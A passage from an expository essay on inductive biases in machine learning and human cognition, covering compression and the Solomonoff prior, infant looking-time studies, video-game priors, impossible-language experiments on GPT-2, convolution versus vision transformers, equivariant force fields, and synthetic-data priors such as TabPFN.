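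Supporters of the view that neural networks have a broad prior often cite compression. A model's log loss is roughly the number of bits it needs to encode the data, so a model that predicts data better can also compress it more. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. It reduced patches of photographs to less than half their original size and speech recordings to about a fifth. PNG, a specialised image format, reduced the patches to 59%, and FLAC, a specialised audio format, reduced the speech to 30%. Patterns that a model learns from text evidently help it find patterns in pictures and sound, as we would expect if it had a broad prior.

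These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while each test used only one gigabyte of data. Kolmogorov complexity includes the length of the whole program, so by that standard the compressed data and the model together are much longer than the original data. The sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the weights if they both train the same network on the data sent so far, because the training code is short. But the network then has to learn from the data it is compressing, without previous training on text.

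A low log loss also doesn't show that a model is close to the universal predictor, because nobody can calculate that predictor's loss. Sterkenburg's objection applies too, since every computable method approximates Solomonoff's prior for some choice of reference machine. The claim needs a more specific test, such as whether networks learn the rules that short programs can express.

Neural networks trained by gradient descent often fail to learn rules that have short descriptions. Suppose each example is a row of 50 random bits, and its label says whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd. Specifying the positions takes 50 bits. If the rest of the rule takes another 50, a universal predictor will make at most 100 mistakes. Solving a set of linear equations almost always recovers the positions from 60 examples. But gradient descent on a standard network makes almost no progress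 when there are many secret positions, because each step follows the slope of the loss, and that slope is nearly the same whichever positions are secret. A small network can compute the rule if it has the right weights, so the failure lies in the search for those weights.

The architecture itself can't implement some other short programs. Goldblum and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the comparison with Solomonoff, point out that a transformer does limited computation per input, so it can't run many simple algorithms that would generalise well. It may instead learn shortcuts that work on the training examples but fail on longer ones. A model can partly overcome this limit by writing out its intermediate steps, or by writing a program and running it. In a single pass, though, a network is more like a fixed circuit than a program that can loop for as long as necessary, so its preference is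 closer to a speed prior than to Solomonoff's prior. Researchers have also tried to bring networks closer to Solomonoff's prior by training them on the output of random programs.

Mingard and colleagues treat the preference for simple functions as a starting point for finding other biases. They think it explains why large networks generalise at all, but not why one good network outperforms another. In their view, much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably came from biases that the optimiser adds. A preference for simplicity also leaves many choices open. If the cows in a set of photographs all stand on grass, a network could label them by their shape or by the green background. The preference favours the background if green is easier to compute, and neither rule if both are equally simple.

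## Experiments on the priors people bring to new tasks

A child who hears the word "cow" in a field is unlikely to think it means grass, though grass fits the example too. The child already expects such words to name objects, and objects to be separate from the ground behind them. A general preference for simple functions includes neither of these expectations. Psychologists test for a suspected expectation by showing infants events that violate it, or by changing a task so that it no longer helps.

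### What infants expect

Infants can't answer questions, but they tend to look longer at things that are new or surprising. In a typical experiment, an infant watches one event until it loses interest, and researchers then time how long it looks at each of two others. The precautions in *Better Together*, a study of whether 14-month-olds expect people to cooperate, are fairly standard. Each infant sat on the lap of a caregiver, who wore darkened glasses to avoid reacting to the screen. A trial ended when the infant looked away for more than two seconds or had looked for 30 seconds in total.

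*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) describes an experiment that Spelke and Philip Kellman ran with four-month-olds. The infants saw a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Kellman and Spelke then removed the block to show either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. If the rod had been still, the infants looked at both for equally long, but if its two ends had moved back and forth together, they looked longer at the pieces, which suggests that they had expected a single object. They also expected one when their chair moved with the rod and kept its image in the same part of their view, so they were following the rod's movement through the room rather than the movement of its image.

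Spelke argues from many such results that people have six systems of core knowledge, about objects, places, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Infants expect objects to persist when out of sight, to be solid and to move along unbroken paths. They also expect agents to pursue goals efficiently, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. In a 2017 experiment by Shari Liu and colleagues, ten-month-olds watched a character work harder to reach one target than another, and then expected it to prefer the one it had worked harder for. Véronique Izard and colleagues found in 2009 that newborns who had heard sequences of 4 or 12 syllables looked longer at pictures with the matching number of shapes. In 1994, Linda Hermer and Spelke hid a toy in a corner of a rectangular room and turned toddlers around until they were disoriented. The toddlers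 searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally, because the walls have the same shape at both. They ignored a blue wall that distinguished the two corners.

These expectations leave a lot out. Infants watched two different toys come out from behind a screen, one at a time. When researchers then removed the screen, the infants were no more surprised to find one toy than two.

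Psychologists disagree about whether the expectations are innate. Spelke thinks the systems work from birth, and cites experiments in which newborn infants and newly hatched chicks kept track of partly hidden objects. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that calling this knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how it develops in each infant. One of Spelke's own examples suggests they are right to ask how it develops. Before mice have seen anything, cells in their eyes produce waves of activity like those that forward movement will later cause. This resembles training data generated by the animal itself, and is hard to classify as either innate or learned. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, have the opposite complaint, that six innate systems are too few.

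Other critics doubt looking time as a measure. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, nine-month-olds watched an agent go to one of two objects, and they looked mostly at that object. The other object was still fairly new to them, so infants who look longer when the agent switches to it may be reacting to its novelty rather than to a change of goal. This objection applies less to the rod experiment, because the infants preferred the broken rod only if they had seen the ends move together.

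Expectations also affect what infants learn next. In a study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, described in *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events*, 11-month-olds saw an object do something impossible, such as vanish behind one screen and reappear from behind another. These infants then explored the object more than infants who had seen an ordinary event, and were more likely to learn something new about it. Whether or not such expectations are innate, adults bring them to new tasks, which is why Chollet based his ARC puzzles on core knowledge.

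### A video game without the usual cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much adults depend on expectations like these in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). In their game, a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or its shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version. The players knew that the arrow keys controlled the game, but they didn't know its goal.

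| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects with misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
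| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Rotating the game so that things fell sideways raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the misleading version, coins and ice cream replaced the dangers, and fire replaced the ladders. Players took 1.8 minutes longer than they did with plain blocks, so having wrong expectations slowed them more than having none.

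Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the prior that things that look alike behave alike. The table supports this ranking less well than it seems to, because the two game versions it rests on each also removed a second cue. The decoys added 3.4 minutes to a version that already had plain blocks, and the mismatched platforms added 2.9 minutes to one that already had disguised empty space. Plain blocks alone added 2.5 minutes to the original game and disguised space alone added 2.9, so all four effects are quite similar. If the effects simply added up, players without any of the cues would have taken 13.5 minutes. They took 20, so people can apparently use one cue to make up for the loss of another. The 20-minute figure may be too low, because many players gave up on that version before finishing and the researchers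 had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

The researchers also checked whether the redrawn games were just harder to look at. They used a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards and starts without expectations about keys or monsters. The full game was too hard for the learners of 2018, so the researchers made a smaller one in which a robot has to reach a princess. Removing the meanings of objects, the distinctness of objects or the look of walkable surfaces did not significantly change the learner's performance. This suggests that people slowed down because they had lost useful expectations. The evidence is weaker because the learner played a different game from the people and the averages included only successful runs.

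Making similar things look different did slow the learner, which needed nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, whose shared filters gave the learner a prior about similarity too.

The experiment can't show how much of people's overall advantage comes from priors. In the small game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the learner needed about 4 million. After the researchers redrew the game to hide what things were and what they were for, people needed 6,500 actions and the learner still needed about 4 million, some 600 times as many. People may have relied on other expectations, such as that gravity would work as usual or that the game would have a goal, or they may learn better from each attempt. The experiment also can't separate core knowledge from what adults have picked up from years of using ladders and playing games.

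### Learning what to expect of new words

Some priors are learned. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed that two- and three-year-olds extend a new noun to objects of the same shape rather than the same size or texture. In 2002 Smith and colleagues spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of categories whose members shared a shape. The children then started to group new objects by shape. Besides the names, they had learned an overhypothesis, which is a generalisation about what kind of generalisation to make.

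Charles Kemp and colleagues described this mathematically in 2007 with a many-sided version of the Beta prior. The setting α again counts imaginary examples, here spread over the possible shapes. If there are ten equally common shapes and a learner has seen one object with a new name, the probability that the next object with that name has the same shape is

(1 + α/10) / (1 + α)

This is about 50% if α is 1.26 and 99.6% if α is 0.005, in which case one example is practically enough. The learner estimates α from the categories it already knows. Learning α this way is consistent with the theorem that meta-learning can't supply a first bias, because the learner must already assume that new categories will resemble old ones.

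*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small transformers acquire an overhypothesis from ordinary next-word prediction. The models were trained on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which the first adjective gives a shape that all blickets share, while colour and texture vary. Kemp's ideal learner recovered an α of 0.005 from these sentences, so they did contain the pattern. Across 120 training runs with three model sizes and eight kinds of text, the models always preferred the right shape for nouns they had seen. For new nouns in the main condition, they scored 51% to 52%, where chance is 50%.

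That second result is weaker evidence than it appears. The main test gave no example of the new noun and asked the model to choose between two shapes. A child who has never seen a zull can't know its shape either, however firmly she believes that all zulls have the same one. A follow-up test was fairer, because it gave the model one sentence about a zull first. The correct shape then rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28, but it rose almost as much when the question was about a different new noun. The models had evidently picked up the shape word without connecting it to zulls. They could hardly have made that connection, since training had never adjusted the numbers that represent the new nouns, and the models processed all of them almost identically. Cacioli also notes that such repetitive sentences may encourage shortcuts. His experiments show that memorising examples doesn't guarantee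 an overhypothesis, but they leave open whether sequence models can form one.

### Impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that people are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages that children can learn. In 2023 he and two co-authors wrote that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, the models lack the human prior. Nobody can test the human half of this claim directly, because raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*. Linguists rely instead on rules that no known language seems to have, such as those that involve counting words.

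In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, some reversed them, and some moved the verb's ending to four words after the verb. The models predicted ordinary English best throughout training. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, but the reversed versions were much closer to English in difficulty, and moving the verb's ending made very little difference.

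Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hard versions would be hard for any learner. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and another version used a different scrambled order for every sentence length. Models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, and they need far more text than a child does. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that every altered version was harder than English, and that a learner's bias can be a soft preference. They add that people may not be so different from the models. Mariacristina Musso and colleagues found in a 2003 experiment that people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. But the participants were adults, and Chomsky's argument is about how children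 acquire language.

Tests on more languages have not settled the matter. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) tested 12 languages and found each one easier to learn than its altered versions, except that Italian was about as easy with neighbouring words swapped. However, real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder than English shuffled in groups of three. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) made 54 comparisons in nine languages, and the real language was easier in only 28, about what we would expect by chance. They split text into words differently and used other training settings. They accept that this might explain the disagreement, but argue that a real bias shouldn't be so fragile. Yet starting weights and optimisers can change a network's bias a good deal, so we should expect some fragility. All these experiments used GPT-2,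 a small model from 2019.

Kallini and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 prefers languages in which words that help predict each other are close together. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues tested this in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026), using artificial languages with six symbols. They interleaved up to nine independent sequences, taking one symbol from each in turn, so the nearest symbol that helped predict the next one could be nine places back. For comparison, they put the same sequences one after another. GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible loss on every language, but took longer to get there when the helpful symbols were further away. A model that fills in missing words, instead of predicting the next one, did not slow down with distance.

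Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily is too strong, since GPT-2 is biased toward nearby clues, as human languages are. But enough data overcomes this bias, which is far weaker than a universal grammar would be. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to install a stronger bias with an extra stage of training.

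### Expectations that fit one world

The original video game and its redrawn versions would be about equally hard for a universal predictor, apart from the bits it needs to describe the pictures, because the same rules generate them all. It could eventually learn any of them. People took 11 times as long without the visual cues. In Ebtekar and colleagues' terms, a person's store of information already contains ladders, keys and monsters, so the original game has a shorter description for people than the redrawn versions do.

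Priors can also keep people from looking for anything better. Dubey and colleagues made another simple game with a robot and a princess, and hid extra rewards in the empty space around them. The 30 people who played it went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

The researchers also made a version of their main game with reversed gravity, scrambled controls and no visual cues. They found it extremely hard to finish, even though they had designed the game and played an earlier version hundreds of times.

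## Comparisons of built-in structure with more training data

People who play a new video game already expect ladders to be for climbing. A network's assumptions have to come from its design or its training data, and often either source is enough. Researchers compare the two by training some models with a structural assumption built in and others without it, then increasing the data or computing power to see whether the difference in performance lasts.

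### Nine weights or a million

Suppose a network receives a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, and its first layer has one unit for each pixel. Connecting every pixel to every unit takes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. If each unit connects only to the 3 by 3 square of pixels around its own position, the layer needs 9,216 weights, ignoring the edges of the image. If all the units also share the same nine weights, the layer needs only those nine. This operation is called a convolution, and the nine weights are a filter. Real networks use many filters in each layer.

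Cutting the distant connections assumes that nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones. Sharing the weights assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A single convolution can find vertical edges all over the picture, but it can't compare opposite corners or apply one rule at the top and another at the bottom. The million-weight layer can do all of these things, but to copy the convolution it would have to learn from examples that 1,015 of each unit's 1,024 weights should be zero and that the other nine should be the same for every unit.

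Convolution is a hard constraint on a single layer, but it restricts a deep network less. After 16 such layers, a unit near the middle can depend on the whole picture. This may partly explain why the convolutional networks that Goldblum and colleagues trained on tabular data still predicted well, although neighbouring columns were unrelated.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of these assumptions. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and handles them like the words of a sentence. Attention, the operation that moves information within a transformer, can link any patch to any other. Before training, nothing in the network indicates which patches are neighbours.

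"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared transformers with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks that have more built-in structure. After pretraining on 1.3 million photographs, the ResNets were more accurate. On random subsets of a much larger collection, a ResNet was far better than a transformer with similar computing requirements at 9 million pictures, but worse at 90 million. With all 300 million, transformers needed only a half to a quarter of the computing power to reach the same accuracy. They also learned some of the structure that convolutions build in, as the position codes for neighbouring patches became similar and parts of the early layers linked only nearby patches.

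Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". The dataset size at which their transformers overtook the ResNet is less certain than it appears, because they used the same settings for every subset and added no extra regularisation for the small ones, where the transformers overfitted most. The ResNet was also an old design by then. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced an updated convolutional network, ConvNeXt, which matched or beat transformers of similar size even after pretraining on a large dataset.

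Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pretrained a convolutional network called NFNet on 4 billion images and compared its ImageNet accuracy with the published results of large vision transformers.

| Network | Type | Pretraining (core hours) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
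| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

This is closer to a tie than a win for convolution, because the transformers had trained on a slightly smaller collection and Smith and colleagues had optimised NFNet for the chips they used to estimate compute hours. Still, if the assumptions of a convolution seriously limited what a network could learn from photographs, the limit should have been visible after training on 4 billion of them.

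Transformers can drop even more structure. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes a transformer that takes single pixels instead of patches, which removes the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, and it gave better results than versions that kept the assumption. However, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels but only 196 patches, and since attention compares every pair, using pixels takes about 65,000 times as many comparisons. Patches are useful partly because they save computation, whether or not they help the network generalise.

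By 2025, developers were using both designs. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters, along with smaller transformers and ConvNeXts trained to imitate it. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection in Edge AI* (2026) notes that the ConvNeXts are meant to run on devices. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), a ConvNeXt was the best model on all seven sets of chest X-rays, though usually by less than a point. On six of them, the winning ConvNeXt had learned from DINOv3's large transformer, so those results don't show that convolution alone would have been enough.

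Extra structure can help transformers too when data are scarce. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) adds information about an image's spatial layout to vision transformers. Larger models gained only marginally when trained on all of ImageNet, but substantially when adapted to small datasets, even with hundreds of millions of parameters. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found a similar pattern in how closely a network's activity matches activity in the brain. A convolutional network modelled on the visual system scored well after very little pretraining, while transformers scored lower at first but could overtake it with more pretraining.

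### Equivariance

If we shift a picture three pixels to the right, the output of a convolution also shifts three pixels to the right. A network is equivariant to a transformation if transforming its input always transforms its output in the matching way:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Suppose a network predicts that the force on one atom of a molecule points along the x-axis. If we turn the molecule by 90 degrees, an equivariant network predicts the same force turned by 90 degrees, whatever its weights are. An ordinary network could predict anything for the turned molecule until it has learned from examples how rotation affects the force.

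Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested how much built-in symmetry saves in training. They simulated 400,000 scenes of rigid objects falling and colliding, then trained a standard transformer and one equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections to predict where the objects would be a moment later. Both networks had some built-in knowledge, since both kept every object rigid.

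Data efficiency is how well a model does with a limited number of examples. The experiments used a fixed computing budget and varied the number of distinct examples by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network had the lower error throughout, and the difference was larger with fewer examples. But randomly rotating and shifting the training scenes, a form of data augmentation, made the ordinary transformer just as data-efficient after thousands of passes through a small dataset.

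Compute efficiency is how well a model does for a given amount of calculation when examples are practically unlimited. Augmentation is no help here, because every example is new anyway. The researchers fitted these curves to the error, where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training:

ordinary transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

Between 10^16 and 10^19 operations, the equivariant network had about half the error of the ordinary transformer. By these formulas, the ordinary transformer would need about 12 times as many operations to match an equivariant one trained with 10^18. But Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant network's software used the chips inefficiently. Much of the advantage could therefore disappear in practice until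 engineers improve the software. Taken literally, the formulas imply that the curves meet near 10^27 operations, but the exponents are too uncertain to tell whether they meet at all.

### Force fields

A molecular force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, so chemists can simulate how the atoms will move. The training data come from slow quantum calculations, and the laws of physics fix the symmetries exactly. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) treats the choice between more built-in physics and more data as unsettled, and the results of scaling studies conflict.

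In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. For each kind, the error fell as a power of the computing used, and a larger exponent means a faster fall.

| Network | How it handles geometry | Exponent | Error left after 1,000 times more computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | No rotation symmetry | 0.14 | 37% |
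| EGNN | Equivariant arrows | 0.17 | 30% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.26 | 17% |
| eSEN | More detailed equivariant features | 0.40 | 6% |

On these figures, built-in symmetry becomes more valuable as models grow. The ranking was the same for actual training time, which answers the main worry about Brehmer and colleagues' result. Teaching the basic network symmetry through augmentation or a penalty for errors on rotated copies left its exponent at about 0.14.

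Other groups have trained strong force fields without building in rotation symmetry. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a plain transformer only atom types, coordinates, charge and spin. With a billion parameters, it was competitive on some measures with a physics-based network trained on the same data with the same computing budget. Its attention between atoms faded with distance and dropped off at 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), about where designers usually cut off interactions by hand. The researchers also trained transformers on invented energies that followed three different distance laws. The transformers' attention reflected which law had been used, more accurately with more data and larger models.

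Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a 730-million-parameter model without built-in rotation symmetry. It scored 0.924 on a standard measure of identifying stable materials, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, and was better at predicting atomic vibrations. A smaller version trained on molecules was more accurate than eSEN on energies in all seven test groups and on forces in five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, and the researchers estimate that the total was about the same.

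They also explain why builders can let a network learn some symmetries from data but not others. They estimated how many altered copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry to within a tenth of an ångström. Rotation takes about 20,000 copies, which is feasible, especially since large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. But the order in which the atoms are listed shouldn't matter either, and 30 neighbouring atoms can be listed in about 2.7 × 10^32 orders. Modern force fields therefore almost always have that symmetry built in.

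A learned symmetry is only approximate, and small errors can have visible effects. One crystal form of titanium is unstable, but its symmetry makes the forces on its atoms cancel exactly, so an equivariant model leaves it unchanged. In the model of Bigi and colleagues, tiny errors kept the forces from cancelling, and the crystal changed into another form. Averaging the predictions over many rotations reduces such errors but didn't prevent this change. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that image networks, whatever their architecture, satisfied symmetries less well on new pictures than on their training pictures.

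Weak baselines probably explain part of the disagreement, as they did in vision. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic network because ordinary transformers became unstable on their task. The basic network got worse as they added layers, and their models had to fit on a single chip with 40 gigabytes of memory. Weak baselines can't be the whole explanation, because making eSEN's geometric features more detailed also raised its exponent. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves don't show that a well-designed network without the symmetry would fall behind, and the newer models suggest that it needn't.

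Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison within a single network design in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*. They tested the network with extra information about the angles and distances between atoms, and without it, so that the network had to infer them. The table shows how much the errors changed when they removed the extra information.

| Parameters | Training structures | Change in energy error | Change in force error |
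|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | +20% | +9% |
| 35 million | 102 million | +15% | +9% |
| 85 million | 4 million | +8% | +10% |
| 85 million | 102 million | −4% | +3% |

With more data, the extra information remained almost as useful to the small model, but its benefit nearly vanished for the larger one. Removing it made the larger network more than three times as fast. The runs on 102 million structures also processed about three times as many examples in total, so longer training may explain part of the change. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that read heart recordings. Transformers trained on unlabelled recordings overtook similarly trained ResNets only when the models were very large, and more data didn't have the same effect. A network evidently needs enough capacity to learn what its designers would otherwise build in.

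### When feedback is slow

More data is an option only where people can collect it. Rozanov and colleagues, who used prompts to pass expert programmers' habits to language models, argue that slow feedback limits Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods using more computation eventually win. A program can score a game of Go in under a second, so a system can learn from millions of games. A million checks take 12 days at one second each, but 114 years at one hour each, which is quick for a chemical synthesis. A thousand laboratories working in parallel could finish in 42 days, but few fields could afford that.

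If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in M attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If the probability p that a single attempt succeeds is one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts make at least one success almost certain, and expert advice adds almost nothing. With only 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 9.5%, and advice that raises p to one in a hundred increases that chance to 63%.

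Their experiment used 100 tasks in writing code for graphics processors, where each check takes minutes. Prompts containing expert advice raised the share of correct programs from 21% to 33% for the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2% to 12% for a general-purpose Qwen model. A version of that Qwen model with more training on code scored 22% without the prompts and 23% with them, so the extra training helped more than the advice, which then added little. The prompts hardly improved the speed of the programs, which was the final goal. The researchers didn't vary how long feedback took, so the experiment supports expert advice for models with little relevant training more than it supports their claim about slow feedback, though the arithmetic behind that claim is convincing without the experiment.

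### Rules that hold everywhere

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that a standard network cannot learn some rules however much data it gets. They trained small ReLU networks, which compute functions made of straight pieces, to compute x² from examples. Going from 5 examples to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of useful bends in the function rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data had mostly helped the network place its bends better.

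A ReLU network with one input, trained to compute x², produces a function that continues as a straight line beyond its last bend. If the training examples and the bends both stop at 4, and the network has learned the correct value and slope there, it will output 784 for x = 100 instead of 10,000. More examples below 4 can't fix this, but a program that multiplies x by itself gives the right answer for every x.

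Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model is exact outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. In their view, the known repairs work because a person built in that structure, and only where the person chose it correctly. The model is also exact only in the respects the designer built in. For example, an equivariant force field handles a molecule in a new orientation exactly, but it still uses a fitted part of the network to predict the force in a bond longer than any in training, and that prediction may be badly wrong.

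This standard is very strict. Chemists make good use of slightly inaccurate force fields, and small errors seldom matter for questions close to the training data. Exactness matters more for distant questions and for long chains of steps, in which errors accumulate. The criterion also accepts systems that find an exact program from examples, so the designer does not always have to supply the particular rule. This approach is more useful for tasks nobody foresaw, because the designer supplies only a language for writing rules.

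### When structure pays and when it becomes a cap

Built-in structure helps when data are scarce, when checking answers is slow, or when a network would need an impossible number of examples to learn a symmetry. It can also help on unfamiliar problems, even if it worsens performance on familiar ones. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) compares two versions of a learned method for drawing samples from probability distributions, one of them equivariant to changes of scale. The equivariant version generalised better to altered problems but did somewhat worse on the kind it was trained on. This is probably because the other version had learned the usual scale of its training problems, which helped only when new problems had the same scale.

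The advantage of built-in structure fades when the model and the training data are both large and the data covers the cases the system will encounter. A correct assumption may then do no harm, as with convolutions for photographs, but builders may still drop it to make the network faster or simpler.

A false built-in assumption limits how accurate a model can become with more data. Many force fields link each atom only to its near neighbours, although electrical forces in large biological molecules act over long distances. Qu and colleagues compared a network with only local links to one that also let every atom exchange information with every other. On biological molecules, the local network had an energy error of 0.40 millielectronvolts per atom after training on 102 million structures. The network with links between all atoms reached 0.32 with only 4 million structures and 0.15 with 102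 million.

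## Experiments that install a prior through synthetic data

Brehmer and colleagues taught an ordinary transformer about rotation by rotating its training scenes, without changing its architecture. Researchers can go much further and invent all of the training data, using a program that generates a huge number of different tasks. They train a network on these tasks before it receives any real data. The generator acts as a prior because the network learns to expect the kinds of task that the generator produces often. Some generators cover a single kind of problem, such as filling in a column of a table, while others are meant to cover everything that a computer can compute.

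### How a data generator becomes a prior

In the first section, Mara gave equal odds to a fair coin and a trick coin that lands heads 80% of the time. She can train a network to use those odds without coding Bayes' rule into it. She writes a program that picks one of the two coins at random and simulates eleven tosses. After running the program millions of times, she trains a network on the results to predict the eleventh toss from the first ten. The training data doesn't record which coin the program picked.

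Take all the runs that open with one particular sequence of eight heads and two tails. The trick coin produced 87% of them, and the next toss was heads in 76%. If the network forecasts heads with probability q in these cases, its average log loss is

−0.76 × log₂ q − 0.24 × log₂(1 − q)

This is 1 bit if q is 0.5 and 0.802 bits if q is 0.8. It is lowest, at 0.795 bits, when q is 0.76, the forecast Mara reached with Bayes' rule. The same holds for every other opening, so a network that minimises its log loss makes Mara's forecasts. To install Josef's prior instead, she would have the program pick the trick coin in only 1% of runs.

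Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, give the general argument. If the generator picks task ν with probability w(ν), its data follow the mixture ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x), and the expected loss of any predictor ρ is

H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, a loss that no predictor can avoid. D(ξ‖ρ) is the extra loss from using ρ's probabilities instead of the mixture's, and it is zero only if the two agree. The expected loss is therefore lowest when ρ = ξ, and ξ's next-symbol predictions are the Bayesian predictions under the prior w. A real network reaches this minimum only if it can represent the mixture and training finds the network weights that do so.

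In small experiments, trained networks come close to exact Bayesian prediction. Genewein and colleagues review one in which a coin's bias changed at hidden moments and researchers could calculate the exact Bayesian forecasts. Over 256 tosses, the networks' total loss was within about a hundredth of a nat (0.014 bits) of the exact method's. The networks had also acquired the prior of the process that generated their training data, since those trained on one pattern of changes did less well on another, as the exact method does. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar match for a transformer trained on a handful of possible distributions. Falck and colleagues, however, found that leading large language models systematically break a rule of Bayesian prediction. The rule is that when the order of the data doesn't matter, the average of the possible forecasts after one more observation must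 equal the present forecast.

The method is useful because people can often sample from a prior even when they can't easily apply Bayes' rule to it. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced the name prior-data fitted networks for models trained this way. These networks approximated Bayesian predictions for two standard families of functions orders of magnitude faster than the usual methods, because most of the computation happens once, during training.

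### TabPFN and invented tables

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues applied this idea to ordinary tables in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). Each row might be a patient, and the task is to predict one column from the others. Their network, TabPFN, trained on about 100 million synthetic tables and no real ones.

To make a table, the generator draws a random diagram of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers into the variables that have no causes and calculates every other variable from its causes, using small neural networks, decision trees or rules that sort values into categories, with some noise added. Some variables become the columns, and one becomes the target. The generator can then distort some values and leave others out, as happens in real records. TabPFN receives some rows with their targets and some without, and learns to predict the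 missing targets. Humans chose the prior that columns are related through chains of causes and that these relationships may be smooth or abrupt. It is general enough to suit both medicine and materials science.

TabPFN makes predictions on a real table in a single pass, without changing any weights. The evaluation covered 57 datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and rescaled the results on each one so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0. The comparison below is with CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees.

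| | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
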